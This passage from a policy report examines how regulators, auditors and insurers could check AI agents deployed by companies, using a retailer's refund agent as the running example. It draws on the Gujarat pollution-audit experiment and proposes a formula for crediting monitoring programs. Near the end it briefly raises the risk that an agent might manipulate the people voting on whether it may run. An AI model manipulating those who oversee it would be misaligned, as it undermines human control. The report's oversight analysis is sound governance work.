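| Private auditor or certifier | Whatever its contract allows | Usually the company it audits | Goes easy on a client that could replace it |
| Insurer | Application forms, any tests it requires, and past claims | The insured company, through premiums | Ignores harm that never leads to a claim |

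A prosecutor has the best access and no financial stake in the outcome. But the retailer has to decide what to spend on its program years before a prosecutor looks at it, and few prosecutors could tell whether a seeded test was well designed.

A regulator that approved programs in advance would remove much of that uncertainty, but it would need a large staff. If 5,000 retailers used AI agents and each inspection took two working days, yearly inspections would occupy about 45 full-time inspectors. A regulator without enough inspectors would probably fall back on reading documents and, judging by New York's hiring law, might read even those poorly. Approval also creates a conflict, because a regulator that later fines the retailer may have to admit that it approved a bad program.

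Private auditors could expand faster than a public agency, and an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk of a claim. But both usually depend on the companies they check for their income.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether this dependence matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who reported pollution readings to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

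Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups, and 240 of them went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made several changes:

- they assigned each factory an auditor at random;
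- they paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent other technicians to repeat the readings at randomly chosen factories;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that agreed with these rechecks.

Duflo and colleagues found that under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but in the rechecks, 59% did.

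Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, which means the old arrangement produced about five times as many false passes. (A Harvard Business School summary understates this by describing audits as 80% more likely to be falsely rosy when the factory chose the auditor.) The factories also polluted less, by a fairly modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

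Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once. They reported falsely for paying clients but more honestly for the central fund, so the original problem was probably not a lack of skill. But the experiment changed assignment, payment and rechecking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A scheme that copied only the central fund might achieve much less.

The method should suit AI agents well, because a second auditor can read exactly the same refund refusals as the first. Pollution changes from day to day, so a second reading may differ from an honest first one. Even fairly rare rechecks would be risky for a dishonest auditor. If an auditor falsified five reports a year, a regulator that rechecked 10% of all reports at random would have a 41% chance of rechecking at least one false report, and a regulator that rechecked 20% would have a 67% chance.

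Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want the AI industry to avoid the same conflict before its audit market grows much larger. They recommend that an auditor's pay never depend on its findings and that audit firms keep audits strictly separate from consulting. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that keep them financially independent of the companies they audit. Under their proposal, a non-profit body with government backing would audit the auditors, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat some of the work, and could withdraw their accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, though not obviously in stricter rules for auditors. The proposal covers only developers of the most capable models.

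### Which AI arrangements reach deployers

Most of the outside checks that AI companies have promised, or that US states have created, also concern developers.

| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord auditors | Controls on the most capable models | Six developers |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers' claims about risks and safety practices | Large developers |
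| Connecticut's pilot verifiers | AI models | Mainly developers |
| ISO 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | Developers and deployers |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A particular agent and the controls around it | Agent vendors and deployers |
| Agent insurance | The likelihood and cost of claims | Developers and deployers |

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although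 Trump called it morally binding.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates, which were set later. Each company has agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December requirement to hire one just by signing a contract.

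The Accord also does not define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct, and the Gujarat results suggest that the gap is serious.

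The retailer has not signed the Accord, and an audit of its model's developer would not show whether anyone reads the refund agent's refusals. The state laws have the same limit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law lets frontier developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. Connecticut's pilot verifiers also assess models, and their findings help companies only in some private lawsuits. The California bill SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have gone further by giving developers a defence to some injury claims if a state-designated private body had certified their model.

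Deployers can have their management systems certified under ISO 42001, a 2023 international standard open to any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI. An accredited certifier checks whether the organisation has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. A certificate would be reasonable evidence that the retailer had organised its program properly. But the certifier does not have to check how often the refund agent misstates customers' rights, so a regulator that gave credit for the certificate alone could easily reward a program that exists only on paper.

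AIUC-1 is closer to what a regulator needs, because it is a standard for AI agents themselves. To get a certificate for one of its own agents, KPMG had to put the agent through independent tests designed to make it fail. Several other certificate holders, such as Harvey and Cursor, sell AI products to other businesses, so the retailer's vendor might have a certificate when the retailer does not. Desai reports that the US accountants' institute now offers the certificate together with an established examination of a company's controls, and that testers repeat the agent tests every quarter.

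The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company created AIUC-1, accredits the auditors who apply it, and sells insurance for AI agents. The insurance business gives the company a reason to want accurate tests, but the company also gains from the standard's popularity, and no separate body accredits its auditors.

Insurers could eventually charge deployers according to how well they monitor their agents. Trout and colleagues, many of whom work in insurance, recommend that insurers run or require performance tests of agents, use the scores to set premiums, and consider which standards an auditor has checked the company against. Most of the risk now falls under general policies that don't mention it or price it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey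 reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks altogether.

An insurer's judgement would also be a poor guide to whether the retailer obeys the law. If the refund agent misleads 500 customers about £40 toasters and none of them claims, the insurer loses nothing. Many policies exclude regulatory fines, so the insurer might have little reason to care whether the CMA punishes the retailer. Insurers are better placed to judge agents whose victims usually notice and sue, such as an agent that deletes a client's records.

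### Two proposals for limiting liability

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal safe harbours for auditors and safety researchers, not for the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues worry that an auditor might refuse to examine the riskiest systems because a lawsuit could cost far more than its fee. They would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as this does not create cases where neither the auditor nor the developer is liable. A deployer would benefit only indirectly, because auditors would be more willing to examine risky systems and more candid.

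Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, do propose protection for deployers. In their model, people affected by an agent contribute a special currency for or against letting it run. The system measures support on each side by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the total:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Five supporters who give 4 units each produce a score of 100, while one opponent who gives 36 produces a score of 36. The supporters win although they contributed only 20 units in total, because the formula gives more weight to the number of contributors than to their wealth. If the margin is large enough, the agent receives a signed licence for a limited amount of computing power, up to a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise.

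Hardware would supply verifiable evidence of which model ran and how much computing power it used. Chandra and colleagues would cap the liability of a deployer that stays within the authorised limits, because few companies would otherwise let outsiders switch off their agents. They exclude agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, and they think the main unsolved problem is that an agent might manipulate the people voting on it.

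The refund agent fits this model badly. A false refusal uses no more computing power than a correct one, so a computing limit would not protect customers. Most shoppers would never vote on a shop's software. The more useful idea is that a company should receive protection only for conduct within limits that somebody can verify. For the retailer, those could be the £200 payment limit and a rule that a person must approve certain refusals.

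### Terms for a deployer's credit

Nobody appears to have published a full set of terms for crediting a deployer's compliance program. The five terms here are therefore this report's own analysis, although most are based partly on existing law or on proposals about developers. They assume that a regulator such as the CMA could offer the retailer a lower fine.

The credit should reduce the fine but not the compensation the retailer owes its customers, as under the US sentencing rules. The retailer may still be better off not monitoring, since its own monitoring uncovered many of the claims it must pay. But much of the compensation is money the retailer should never have kept, and letting it keep some would make the misled customers pay for its compliance program. If the incentive is too weak, it would be fairer to increase the fine for retailers that do not monitor their agents, as Arlen and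 Kraakman propose.

The size of the credit should depend on demonstrated results. One simple rule would be:

credit = maximum credit × coverage × detection rate

Coverage is the share of the agents' actions that the retailer monitors. The detection rate is the lowest rate that its seeded tests support at 95% confidence, counting a violation as detected only if a person recognised it. With coverage of 92% and a detection rate of 95%, a maximum credit of 60% would give the retailer about 52%, which is less than the 58% it needed in the earlier example. A maximum of 75% would be enough, giving it about 66%. Under that maximum, a retailer with the same coverage that caught only a fifth of violations would get less than 14%.

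Any such formula gives companies a reason to improve the score instead of the program. Brundage and colleagues raise the same concern about audits of developers and want auditors to choose their own methods and protect their tests from gaming. For deployers, the regulator could assign an auditor at random to write the seeded tests, change them every year and read a random sample of real refusals. The retailer could still prepare for the kinds of violation it expected the auditor to plant, but the easiest way to do well on a sample of real refusals is to make fewer wrongful ones. If the sample showed many more violations than the retailer had reported, the regulator should withhold the credit even if the formula would grant it.

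Credit should also lapse when the agent changes substantially. This follows a proposal by Brundage and colleagues for certifying developers. Each certificate would list the model version and settings it covers, and the certifier would downgrade or review it after a material change. Quarterly tests alone would not be enough, because a vendor could replace the model the day after a test and leave the new one untested for almost three months. For a deployer, material changes would include a new model, wider permissions, a new kind of task and new instructions about customers' rights, but not a spelling correction.

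Vendors update their products often, and a retailer that lost its credit each time might postpone even urgent security fixes. The regulator could let the retailer install such a fix immediately and keep its credit if it repeated the relevant tests within, say, two weeks. Other changes could wait for testing, which software can largely automate. Deciding which changes count as material would still be difficult, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this even for developers.

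Developer and deployer should each answer for what they control. Suppose a vendor's unannounced update to a retailer's AI agent raises the share of refusals that are wrongful from 1% to 10%. The retailer could not have prevented the first few wrongful refusals, but a random sample of 59 refusals would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one. The retailer should therefore keep its credit for the period before a reasonable program would have noticed the change, but lose it for the weeks afterwards if it did not check. The vendor should answer for failing to announce the update.

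Dividing responsibility could leave customers caught between two companies that blame each other. To prevent this, the retailer should compensate its customers in full and then recover the vendor's share. The division would affect only the companies' fines and what they owe each other. Small retailers may lack the bargaining power to get test results or notice of updates from a large vendor, so the law might have to require vendors to supply both.

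Finally, small firms need a realistic chance of earning the credit. Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market, and the same is true of deployers. A £20,000 audit would cost 2% of turnover for a shop turning over £1 million, but 0.004% for a retailer turning over £500 million. A regulator could instead charge every small firm in the scheme £1,000 a year and use the money to audit one in twenty at random. The other firms would rely on their vendors' test results and a few checks of their own, knowing that an auditor might examine them next.

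This gives the customers of small firms weaker protection, since an auditor would visit a given shop only once every twenty years on average. But a shop's agent usually affects far fewer people, and if the alternative is a scheme that small firms ignore, it would not protect their customers at all. The cheaper terms should not cover a small firm whose agent can move clients' savings, or a large retailer that has put each of its agents into a separate small company.
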